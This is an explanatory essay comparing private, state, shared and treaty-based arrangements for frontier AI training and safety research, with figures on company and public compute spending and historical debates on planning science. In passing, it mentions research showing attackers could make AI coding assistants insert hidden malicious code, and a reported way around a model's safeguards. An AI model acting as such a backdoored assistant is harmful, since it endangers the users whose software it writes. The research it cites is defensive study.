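# Who should run frontier AI training and safety research: governments, firms or international bodies?

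## What does it mean for frontier AI to be run publicly, privately or internationally?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At present, these are large models that write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out increasingly long tasks on a computer. A few private companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that no national government or international organisation was publicly known to run a frontier project of its own.

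Some people think one or more governments should own or run frontier AI training and safety research, and they usually propose a twentieth-century model. The most common are the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the atomic bomb; CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together; Intelsat, a satellite network in which governments held shares; and a 1946 plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. Others would leave the work with companies and strengthen public oversight of them, or would move only safety research into public institutions.

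### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier training run is the computation that produces a model at or near the highest capability of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. The next stage, pre-training, uses the most compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Pre-training runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The model itself is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are its weights. When the model makes mistakes on the training data, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little.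 The result is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the run.

Post-training makes this raw model useful. Staff train it further on chosen examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. This takes less compute than pre-training but a great deal of labour. The developer then adds filters, web access and an interface, deploys the system, and monitors and updates it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers rent their chips instead of owning them, so even a wholly private project may train its model on another company's machines.

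Training a model and selling it are also separate steps. A company can use a new model for its own work before any customer sees it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outsiders know especially little about such internal use. When a developer does release a model, it can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send requests through an API, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them.

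Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended, testing them, and limiting the harm when they fail. Much of it requires access to a trained model, and how much access depends on the work. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues note in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that people who design tests, or who try to provoke a model into misbehaving, can work through an API. People who study a model's inner workings need its weights and design, though perhaps not those of the newest model. In both cases, researchers who have not trained a frontier model must get access from someone who has.

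### Five questions

Asking who runs frontier AI involves five questions: who owns the chips, data centres and weights, who pays, who does the work, who decides what to train and what to release, and who receives the benefits. Those benefits include profits, use of the model, and any scientific or military advantage it brings.

In an ordinary company, funding, ownership and control usually go together, but in AI policy they are often separated. The Indian government has allotted 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips to Sarvam AI, a private start-up in Bengaluru, according to Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?*. It covers up to 40 per cent of the compute costs of the firms it selects, and in Sarvam's case it was reportedly considering a stake of 1 to 2 per cent in exchange, as Raj reported in *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions*. The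 state therefore pays a large part of Sarvam's compute bill but would own very little of the company. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions two American proposals that separate profit from control. Non-voting public shares would pass AI profits to citizens without giving them a say in the company's decisions, while golden shares would let a government veto a decision when public safety is at risk but would bring in hardly any money.

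A private contractor that works for a state is the hardest arrangement to classify. Bostrom points to American arms makers such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The US government typically owns no part of them, yet it controls them more tightly than most other private businesses. It is their main customer, issues security clearances, restricts what they may share with foreigners, stations staff in their plants, and can order them to put government work first.

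Suppose a government commissioned an AI model on those terms and forbade any release without its consent. Shareholders would own the company and perhaps the chips, while the contract would determine who owned the weights. Taxpayers would pay for the training run, although private investors had already funded the company carrying it out. Company engineers would train the model and make the daily decisions about how to do so, but the state would decide who could use it. Shareholders would receive the profit, and the state would gain the capability. One observer could call this nationalisation and another could call it free enterprise, and two or three of the five answers would support each description.

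Strictly, nationalisation means that a state takes ownership of a firm or its assets. Soft nationalisation is a looser term for growing state control over a firm's models, customers or releases while ownership stays private. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that even this distinction can mislead, because the real disputes are about who holds a model, who may use it and who can authorise its release. Its main example is Fable 5, a publicly available Anthropic model. In 2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to the model, with no change in ownership, because of a reported way around its safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem limited. Cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision, and it remained unclear afterwards who had the authority to make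 it.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government should have the power to block training or releases. Eleven weeks after his first appeal for oversight, Congress had passed no such law, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report.

### The main options

Private development under regulation is the option closest to how frontier AI is run today. Companies own, fund and staff the work and decide what to train, while the law limits what they may build or sell. Bostrom's proposal, open global investment, is a variant in which people worldwide can buy shares in the companies developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, or AGI).

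A state-steered or part-owned firm stays mostly or wholly in private hands, but the state shapes its choices through shares, cheap compute, large orders or vetoes. The state can own shares without controlling the firm. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes that governments hold such shares through a separate fund with few or no voting rights, arguing that a government cannot credibly be a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once unless it keeps those roles well apart.

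In a national project, one government owns the assets and sets the aims, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb. Private contractors may still do much of the work.

States that share a scientific laboratory can pool more money and equipment than any of them could afford alone. The usual template is CERN, whose council gives each member state one vote and decides by simple majority, according to an assessment of a "CERN for AI" by Chatham House, a London policy institute. That label covers several proposals for a shared, publicly funded AI laboratory, some of which would train frontier models while others would only study their safety.

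A treaty-based monopoly goes much further. States would create one organisation for frontier training and forbid such training everywhere else, much as the 1946 plan would have done with dangerous atomic work. Setting up a shared laboratory would not create this monopoly by itself because, as Bostrom points out, rival companies and national projects would continue unless every capable state agreed to stop them.

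Hybrids divide the work and authority among different bodies. Companies might train the models while a public agency decides whether to release them, or governments might become shareholders in a single commercial developer, as they were in Intelsat.

| Option | Who owns the assets? | Who pays? | Who does the work? | Who decides on training and release? | Who receives the benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
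| Private firms under regulation | Shareholders | Investors and customers | Company staff | The company, within the law | Shareholders and customers; the state through taxes |
| State-steered or part-owned firm | Mostly private shareholders | Investors and customers, with state subsidies or orders | Company staff | The company, under state pressure or veto | Shareholders; the state through its stake or priority use |
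| National project | One state | Its taxpayers | Public employees and contractors | The government | That state first, others as it sees fit |
| Laboratory shared by states | Member states jointly | Member states, sometimes with firms | Laboratory staff and visiting researchers | A council of members and the laboratory's management | Members, and everyone where the laboratory publishes |
| Treaty-based developer with a monopoly | The international organisation | Member states, later perhaps users | Its own staff | Its governing board, for the whole world | Members, in shares that the treaty fixes |
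| Hybrid (example: private training, public release authority) | Shareholders | Investors and customers; taxpayers fund the authority | Company staff; public examiners | The company on training, the authority on release | Shareholders and customers; the public through safer releases |

The columns don't show whether anyone else may train frontier models. Of the six options, only the treaty monopoly settles this by definition. A national project could replace a country's private developers or compete with them. An arrangement in which only one organisation in a country or bloc may carry out frontier training runs is called a centralised project, and that organisation could be a ministry or a licensed private company.

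Real projects fit the rows loosely. On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative, a shared laboratory with a strong private element. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* answers most of the five questions about it. A consortium of states will be the shareholder of a non-profit company. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, partly as machine time and engineering help, and the states are considering providing 100 million chip-hours of public compute a year. The laboratory will hire the researchers and choose the projects. It is not yet settled who will benefit, because the founders have not fixed the licences for results, models or weights.

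A year's compute allotment would keep a hundred thousand chips running for a thousand hours, or about six weeks, which is the scale of one large pre-training run. That is enough for serious research, but not for the continual training and retraining that a frontier developer does.

### Building AI and inspecting those who build it

In September 2026, ten weeks before the European launch, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). That body and the new laboratory would have very little in common, though both could fairly be called "international AI bodies".

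Ho and colleagues distinguish two jobs. Science and technology includes developing frontier AI and conducting safety research, while rule-making and enforcement includes setting standards and monitoring compliance. Their precedents for joint safety research are CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment. For rule-making and enforcement, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks what states do with nuclear material, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets air-safety standards. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, another frequent comparison, does neither job because it assesses the science and leaves the decisions to governments.

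A developer needs chips, power, engineers and a secure place to keep its weights. An inspectorate needs a right to information, staff who can judge what they find, and a way to penalise those who refuse to cooperate, but it can do without its own training cluster. States might report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or inspectors might visit large data centres, roughly as the IAEA visits nuclear sites. Member countries can impose the penalties. Countries refuse flights from places without ICAO certification, and Ho and colleagues suggest they could refuse AI imports on the same principle.

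The two institutions address different concerns. A new laboratory would do little to stop a careless company from building something dangerous, because it would have no authority over that company. If the concern is that too few countries share in the technology, an inspectorate would be of little use, and Ho and colleagues list compliance monitoring as no help in spreading the benefits. One organisation could try to do both, and the IAEA already combines the roles somewhat, since it also keeps a bank of reactor fuel. But a body that trained frontier models and policed frontier training would have to inspect itself, which would reproduce Kalash's conflict of interest at the international level.

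Training and safety research may also need to be run by different organizations. Customers pay for a trained model, but a method for making models reliable helps many people who never paid for it. That makes it a public good in the economist's sense, and each company or country has reason to spend too little on it. Ho and colleagues give this as a reason for a joint safety project. But separating safety research from training could be difficult, because developers do much of their testing during post-training, in the same building and often in the same week as the training it is meant to correct. Chatham House and Ho and colleagues both worry that a separate institute would draw safety researchers away from the systems they need to understand, and Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments as a partial remedy.

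A person can consistently want companies to train the models and governments to fund the safety research jointly. But a jointly funded institute would study models it did not control, and companies would set the terms of access unless the law did.

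## Who pays for and runs frontier AI work today?

Companies can set the terms of access because they own or rent nearly all the machines that frontier work needs. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, are the biggest buyers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. That figure covers long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment, and excludes most salaries.

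In January the four companies expected to spend at least $640 billion over the year. By July they expected to spend $720–745 billion, and at the end of October they expected to spend $720–740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion only because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

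Some of this spending is not on AI, though The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* counts it all that way. Amazon's total also includes warehouses and a delivery network. Most of the third-quarter money went on chips and server sites, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. A more exact breakdown is hard to get from company accounts because the same data centres store customers' files, rank advertisements and answer chatbot queries. Frontier training runs account for a smaller part of the spending. The totals are still a fair guide to how much capacity private developers can use, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google also rent machines to OpenAI and Anthropic.

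Some developers plan to invest heavily themselves. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Finance.ua reported that SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, budgeted $88.1 billion of investment for 2026 and $278 billion for 2027, with the 2027 sum going to its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, which is enough power for several hundred thousand chips.

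All this money comes from customers, lenders and shareholders, and it is less secure than it looks. In the first nine months of 2026, the four big companies took in $498 billion from their operations and invested $496.7 billion, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Fitzgerald puts investment in those nine months of 2026 above $515 billion, perhaps because he counts some leased equipment. Alphabet has planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. When Alphabet reported its results in October, its shares lost nearly $500 billion in value in a day. Private funding could shrink quickly if investors stopped expecting good returns, and a government that relied on these companies would have no control over when that happened.

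### What the United States pays for

The largest American public programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the programme, whose stated aim is to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. That figure is a cumulative pledge, not an annual budget.

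Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion in the 2027 budget for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing. According to *PRESIDENT RELEASES FY 27 BUDGET REQUEST*, the money was for seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge. A Senate draft of November 2026 would give Genesis work about $468 million across three offices, which is roughly what the four big companies together spend in five hours. In late November Congress had still not agreed the year's budget, and the laboratories were running on the previous year's funding under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. The programme's director, Darío Gil, rejected reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

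Companies have filled part of the gap. In *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, Wilkinson (2026) reported in October that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others had put $2.4 billion of AI tools and compute credits into the programme. A month later, FedScoop reported a figure of $2.5 billion. Credits are worth less to a government than cash because scientists can spend them only on the donor's machines or models, which the donor chooses.

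Genesis supported 297 projects in its first year. Of the 278 that the department chose in July, universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. The work is applied science. One team is building a computer model of a fusion device so that operators can plan each pulse faster, and another uses language models to propose molecules that capture rare-earth metals. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* explains that the teams usually own what they invent and the government receives a right to use it. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* shows that the October awards went to similar work, and none was for a general-purpose model to rival those of OpenAI or Google.

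The programme's first dedicated machine could not train one anyway. Lux, at Oak Ridge, opened in November 2026 with just over 4,000 AMD chips, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Its peak speed is 20 exaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, at the 8-bit precision that developers often use in training. If all of Lux worked on one model for 90 days at 40 per cent of that peak, a respectable rate for a long run, it would complete about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and the largest runs of 2025 at several times 10²⁶, so Lux could have produced the best model of 2023 but not that of 2025. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* reports that Genesis gets only half the machine's time, with the other half going to AMD, which shared the cost.

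A much bigger machine has been slower to appear. In October 2025 Nvidia, Oracle and the Energy Department announced that Argonne would house Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and the smaller Equinox, with 10,000 (HotHardware, *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*). Nine months later the laboratory was asking industry how to finance and build a supercomputing centre of the same 100,000-chip size. Smith (2026) reported in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that the first phase alone would need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months. With that many chips the laboratory could attempt a frontier training run, but private partners would have paid for most of the equipment, and thousands of scientists would be waiting for time on it.

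The other American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), has the more modest aim of giving universities, students and small companies access to compute, data and models that they could not otherwise afford. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, started it as a pilot in January 2024. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 projects, with help from over 25 private partners, according to NSF. The agency has now chosen the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a permanent operations centre. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) reported a budget of $35 million a year when NSF invited bids, but Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* describes the final award as $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. In either case, the money pays for coordination,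 while most of the computers come from other federal programmes and from companies. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* notes that Congress has not yet given NAIRR a permanent basis in law.

The NSF does not claim that NAIRR can compete at the frontier. Ellen Zegura, a senior official there, said in FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* that the agency "will be priced out of" the very highest end of computing. She wants researchers to have the level just below, close enough that tested ideas can move up to the largest machines. Some of the research at that level is safety work that does not need a frontier training run. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team in Louisiana that showed how attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code, and a project at Northeastern University that will let researchers examine the internal computations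 of large language models.

NSF requested $655 million for all its AI work, from university grants to computing, in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The same request would have cut the agency's overall budget by about half. NSF is also putting $100 million into regional computing hubs. In its announcement of the hubs, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that states, universities, philanthropists and companies can together buy compute on a scale that no federal programme could reach alone.

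### Europe, Britain and a public Swiss model

The European Union buys supercomputers jointly with its member states through EuroHPC. Its AI factories are publicly funded machines with staff who help researchers and small companies use them. EuroHPC, the German government and the state of Baden-Württemberg are paying for the €55 million computer at HammerHAI, the AI factory in Stuttgart, according to HPE, the computer's manufacturer. A company can train a specialised industrial model on a machine of this size. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund to help build several much larger "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips and with private investors as partners.

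Britain's largest public AI supercomputer is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost £225 million. The government has promised to increase its public research compute twentyfold by 2030. Even then, most of the computing time would go to many separate research groups.

Some research teams have used public supercomputers to train complete large language models. One group trained EuroLLM on a EuroHPC machine in Barcelona. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained Apertus on a national machine and released it in September 2025. They published the weights along with the training data and methods, which commercial developers almost never do. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training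 takes six operations per weight per token, so the run needed about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the estimate for GPT-4, which was released two and a half years earlier, and one or two per cent of the largest runs of 2025.

The Apertus model is useful for studying how training works and for public services that want to know what went into their software, but it was never at the frontier. In a comparable US project, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI is building fully open models for scientists with $75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia.

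| Programme | Public money | Compute | Purpose | Could it carry out a frontier training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | About $7m a year for the operations centre, on the lower report | Shared time on federal machines and company clouds | Access for universities, students and small firms | No |
| Genesis Mission (US) | $468m for 2027 in the Senate draft; over $5bn pledged by agencies in total | Half of Lux, or about 2,000 chips' worth; a 100,000-chip centre is seeking finance | AI for science | Not on Lux; possibly at the larger centre |
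| EuroHPC AI factories | €55m once for the Stuttgart computer | Over 15 exaflops at low precision in Stuttgart | Research and smaller companies | No |
| EuroHPC gigafactories | A proposed €20bn fund, with no fixed annual sum | About 100,000 chips each, as planned | Training large European models | Possibly, once built |
| UK public compute | £225m once for Isambard-AI | 5,448 chips | Academic and public research | No |
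| Apertus (Switzerland) | Drawn from public research budgets | Time on Alps, a machine with over 10,000 chips | A fully open model | No; its own run was far smaller |

### How China steers its laboratories

China also has powerful public supercomputers. LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, has led the Top500 ranking since June 2026, according to The Vanguard USA. The ranking is based on the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation, so it is a weak guide to how well a machine can train AI. China's best-known AI models come from companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are private technology groups, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Zhipu is better described as semi-private because several city governments have invested in it.

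Beijing steers these companies mainly by controlling what they may offer to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers Chinese users a chatbot that can influence public opinion. The rules exempt models that are not offered to the public, so a Chinese laboratory can train a model without this approval, and the state's strongest formal check comes at release.

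The Chinese state also influences developers through money and supply. Ministries, state banks and state-owned companies are large customers, so developers that want their business have reason to build what they need. Several cities give start-ups vouchers for subsidised compute. Regulators have also pressed companies to buy Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's, which affects how fast a laboratory can train models. Developers can also see where demand will be from national plans such as the AI Plus programme of August 2025, which set targets for the use of AI across industry, science and government.

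With these tools, Beijing has little reason to take over the laboratories. Private investors and the technology groups' own profits pay for much of the work, and a state owner would have to replace that money. Officials would also have to choose which teams to back, and they have a poor record of doing so. No ministry had chosen DeepSeek, which startled the American industry in January 2025, as a national champion. Chinese companies have also found many users abroad by publishing their models' weights, and outright state ownership would give other governments a further reason to ban those models.

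If American export controls left China with enough advanced chips for only one very large training run, competing laboratories might each have too few for such a run, and the government would have a much stronger case for ordering them to share their chips.

### The argument for public AI

American advocates of a larger state role have argued mostly that it would make the government more independent of private companies. In September 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at Vanderbilt University, published *The National Security Case for Public AI*, which called for the government to own and operate parts of the AI supply chain, from data centres to models, and to regulate private AI companies much as it regulates public utilities. The group argued that public AI, existing alongside private AI, would give the state an option that no contractor could withhold over a political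 disagreement, and that officials who had built such systems would be better at judging what companies tried to sell them. It also argued that the government could not lead in safety research without its own frontier models, and that if a dangerously capable system appeared, accountable public employees in a secure facility should be the first to deal with it.

Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who worked on government supercomputers before moving to the AI industry, replied in *A critique of the call for public AI*. His main objection is about staffing. The Vanderbilt group expected "mission-driven" employees to cost less, but Lockwood says no such people exist in AI. He argues that the government would have to pay its best engineers more than the president, and that they would still have to work in an organisation that makes decisions by consensus and rarely dismisses anyone. He adds that a public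 data centre might stand idle for weeks when Congress fails to pass a budget, which no private owner would accept.

He thinks the Energy Department and the NSF have bought excellent supercomputers for decades by working closely with industry, and he wants them to continue. When the Vanderbilt group claimed that contracting takes longer than building in-house, he replied that this was untrue. He does, however, call it intractable for the state to duplicate the frontier companies' work.

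Two years of experience support several of his points. Genesis is close to the partnership he recommended, and Lux opened little more than a year after AMD and the department agreed to build it. Other purchases take longer. Two machines for Los Alamos, first announced in October 2025, are not due until 2027 and 2028 (Bennet, 2026, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*). He was right to worry about budgets, as the rejected $1.2 billion request shows. The staffing record is also poor, though not only because of pay. The NSF lost more than 500 workers in 2025, according to FedScoop, while the administration was cutting the federal workforce generally.

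The Vanderbilt group was right about the government's dependence on companies. Zhang Zhipeng, in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, calls the American state a "mere tenant" under Genesis because it must negotiate for access to technology that companies own. That slightly overstates the case, since the programme has its own laboratories and a half share in Lux, but it describes the donated models and credits well. Lockwood had asked for one example of a major technology company withholding its product from the government over policy. Anthropic provided one in February 2026, when it refused to lift its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. People who approve of those limits will be glad that a company could impose them, but the government could not use a model as it wished and had no equivalent of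 its own.

We can't tell from this whether a well-funded public laboratory could train a frontier model, because no government is publicly known to have paid for one. The American programmes have not trained one, but they never set out to. Apertus is better evidence because a public team completed a large training run and published everything, but the Swiss team did not need a hundred thousand chips or a salary budget to match OpenAI's. The NAIRR projects suggest that the Vanderbilt group asked for more than it needed for safety research. Researchers can do a good deal with open models and a moderate amount of public compute, but they cannot use them to find out what the newest private models do.

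## What would be gained by pooling compute and researchers in one planned project?

The public machines running in 2026 are too small for a frontier training run, but the companies together have far more chips than any one of them uses to train a single model. A government that merged their data centres and staff could attempt a much larger run without first building anything. The argument that this would be more efficient rests on three premises: training has economies of scale, rivals waste money by repeating each other's work, and a state can give one customer priority in every queue.

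Economies of scale in training are unusually strong. A developer pays for a training run once and can then copy the weights at almost no cost, however many people use them. Combining two models that were each trained on half the compute does not produce the model that the full amount would have. Larger runs have so far given better models fairly predictably, though with diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase in compute cuts the model's error by a roughly constant proportion. Five companies that pooled their chips would get a better model than any of them has now, but it would be far less than five times better.

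Duplication is harder to measure. Each developer cleans much the same public text, runs its own small experiments to choose a design, and keeps the results secret, so one company may repeat an experiment that has already failed at another. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a simple probability model in which some duplication is worthwhile, because a second attempt raises the chance that somebody succeeds, but competing firms can spend more on research than is good for society. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of their spending is waste in this sense. Some duplication also serves as a check, as when a second laboratory reaches the same result by another route.

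Merging research teams would end the secrecy between them. It would also speed up the work, but not in proportion to the number of researchers added, because adding people to a development project brings diminishing returns (Scherer, 2011, *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*).

The third premise concerns powers that no company has. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president make suppliers put government orders ahead of others. Officials invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). A project with this backing could get chips and gas turbines sooner, but priority would not increase the supply, at least at first, so other buyers would wait longer. A government can also speed up permits, but it can do that for every developer without a single project.

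### Epoch AI's estimate

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated the gain. They supposed that the US government would consolidate the private sector's AI resources in one project and spend as large a share of GDP on it as it had on earlier national projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in today's economy. NASA's budget at the peak of the Apollo programme was about 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. They took the higher figure and assumed three years of spending, starting from the price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip.

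| Step | Assumption | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $244bn a year for three years | $732bn |
| Spending on hardware | 80 per cent of the total | About $586bn |
| Speed of the chips | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar in the first year, improving by 30 per cent a year | 1.7 × 10²² operations a second |
| Length of the run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations at full speed |
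| Speed achieved in practice | 40 per cent of the maximum | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which doubles the speed | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

That is about 300 times the estimate Berg and Ho give for Grok 3, an xAI model that was then the largest known, and nearly 6,000 times their figure for GPT-4. They also extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project got most of the resulting American stock, equivalent to 27 million H100s, which gave about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, lies between the two estimates. Developers had been increasing the compute in their largest runs about fourfold a year, and at that pace they would have reached this size roughly two years later.

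The second method counts only chips that American companies were already on course to buy. Most of the acceleration would therefore come from one owner using those chips for a single training run, rather than from new spending.

Berg and Ho also estimate that a merger by itself would make the largest training run four to five times larger, if the combined project devoted the same fraction of its compute to that run as the separate developers had. At fourfold growth a year, this is about one year of scaling. The rest of the two-year gain seems to depend on giving a single run a larger share of the chips, which would leave fewer for customers and experiments. The gain from merging would come only once, and compute would then grow no faster than before unless funding or chip supply grew faster. A reorganisation that disrupted the laboratories for a year could cancel the whole gain.

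Berg and Ho's electricity estimate looks optimistic. They calculate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, about eight times what Colossus 2 uses, and suggest that gas-fired plants already planned for 2027, with a capacity of 8.8 gigawatts, could supply it. They multiply the chips' power by a utilisation of 0.4, the same figure they use for speed, but a chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed generally draws much more than 40 per cent of its rated power. Without that factor, the chips would need about 18.5 gigawatts, more than double the planned gas capacity. Spreading the run over several sites would help, because much of the difficulty is in bringing so much power to one place.

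Berg and Ho also list several limits. Engineers prepare for a much larger training run with a series of trial runs, which take time regardless of funding. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected. A government might start such a project only in response to a war, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. One very large buyer would also push up prices. Berg and Ho assume ample political support and do not predict that any government will attempt this.

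By 2026 the premise that a pooled project would have more money than companies was much weaker. The four biggest companies planned to invest $720–740 billion that year, about as much as the project Epoch imagined would have spent in three years. This is roughly 2.4 per cent of the GDP figure behind Epoch's estimate. Not all of it is for AI, but even a third would match Apollo's peak share of GDP.

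A government would therefore add little by matching the companies' budgets. It would have a real advantage if investors became too worried to invest, because it could keep funding the work. It could also combine chips that the companies keep separate, and nearly all of the efficiency gain would have to come from doing this.

### Bernal and Polanyi on planning science

A bigger training run is of limited use if the research behind it gets worse. Scientists argued about whether planning improves or damages research long before large AI models existed.

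The best-known British advocate of planning was J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and Marxist. *The Social Function of Science* (Bernal, 1938) argued that the technical means of ending hunger, war and most disease already existed, and that these evils persisted only because political and economic systems were out of date. Bernal thought that a well-funded scientific effort, which no one had yet made, might also end other evils, such as unpleasant work. He believed that capitalism had helped science develop at first but now prevented its full use, and he expected a single, socialised world organisation of science to replace it.

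Bernal expanded the essay into a book the next year. According to The New York Review of Books, he foresaw in detail the administrative methods by which any government could direct science, and most industrial countries were using them by the mid-1950s. Bernal had assumed that only a centrally planned socialist state would choose to use these methods, but their wider adoption shows that they do not depend on his politics. They also do not require command. He wrote that in science "Not orders, but advice, determine action," and he wanted scientists to agree on common aims and pursue them willingly, with enough money. That is a good argument for public funding of work that markets neglect, but he gave no evidence that a single organisation would make discoveries faster.

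Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a social theorist, thought a single planned project would make discoveries much more slowly. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he imagines a group trying to complete a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces among helpers in separate rooms would fail, because few of the pieces in any one room would fit together. The helpers do best when they work on the same puzzle in sight of one another, so that whenever one of them fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. Under a single director, the group would be only as effective as the person giving the instructions.

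Polanyi argued that scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading each other's published results and choosing their next problems accordingly. He thought a planner could not improve on this because nobody knows in advance where a discovery will lead. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity when asked on a BBC programme.

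Polanyi also described a British attempt at planning. In 1945 the University Grants Committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. After a year of committee work, the society sent out seven recommendations for new research schools. One called for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody had told Polanyi about it, though he was then a chemistry professor at Manchester. The episode shows that this committee had little to offer and could not enforce its recommendations. It is weak evidence about a planner with a large budget and its own laboratories, and Polanyi excluded from his argument research in industrial and government laboratories, which is where frontier AI work takes place.

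Polanyi's jigsaw analogy, in which helpers do best when they can see each other's progress and choose their own pieces, does not clearly favour today's AI companies, because they hide their methods from each other. They learn something from rivals' products, published weights and the staff they hire away, but much less than academic scientists learn from journals. A merger would let all the researchers see each other's work. Polanyi would still object to a director who assigned the tasks, and if the project were secret, scientists outside it would see even less than they do now.

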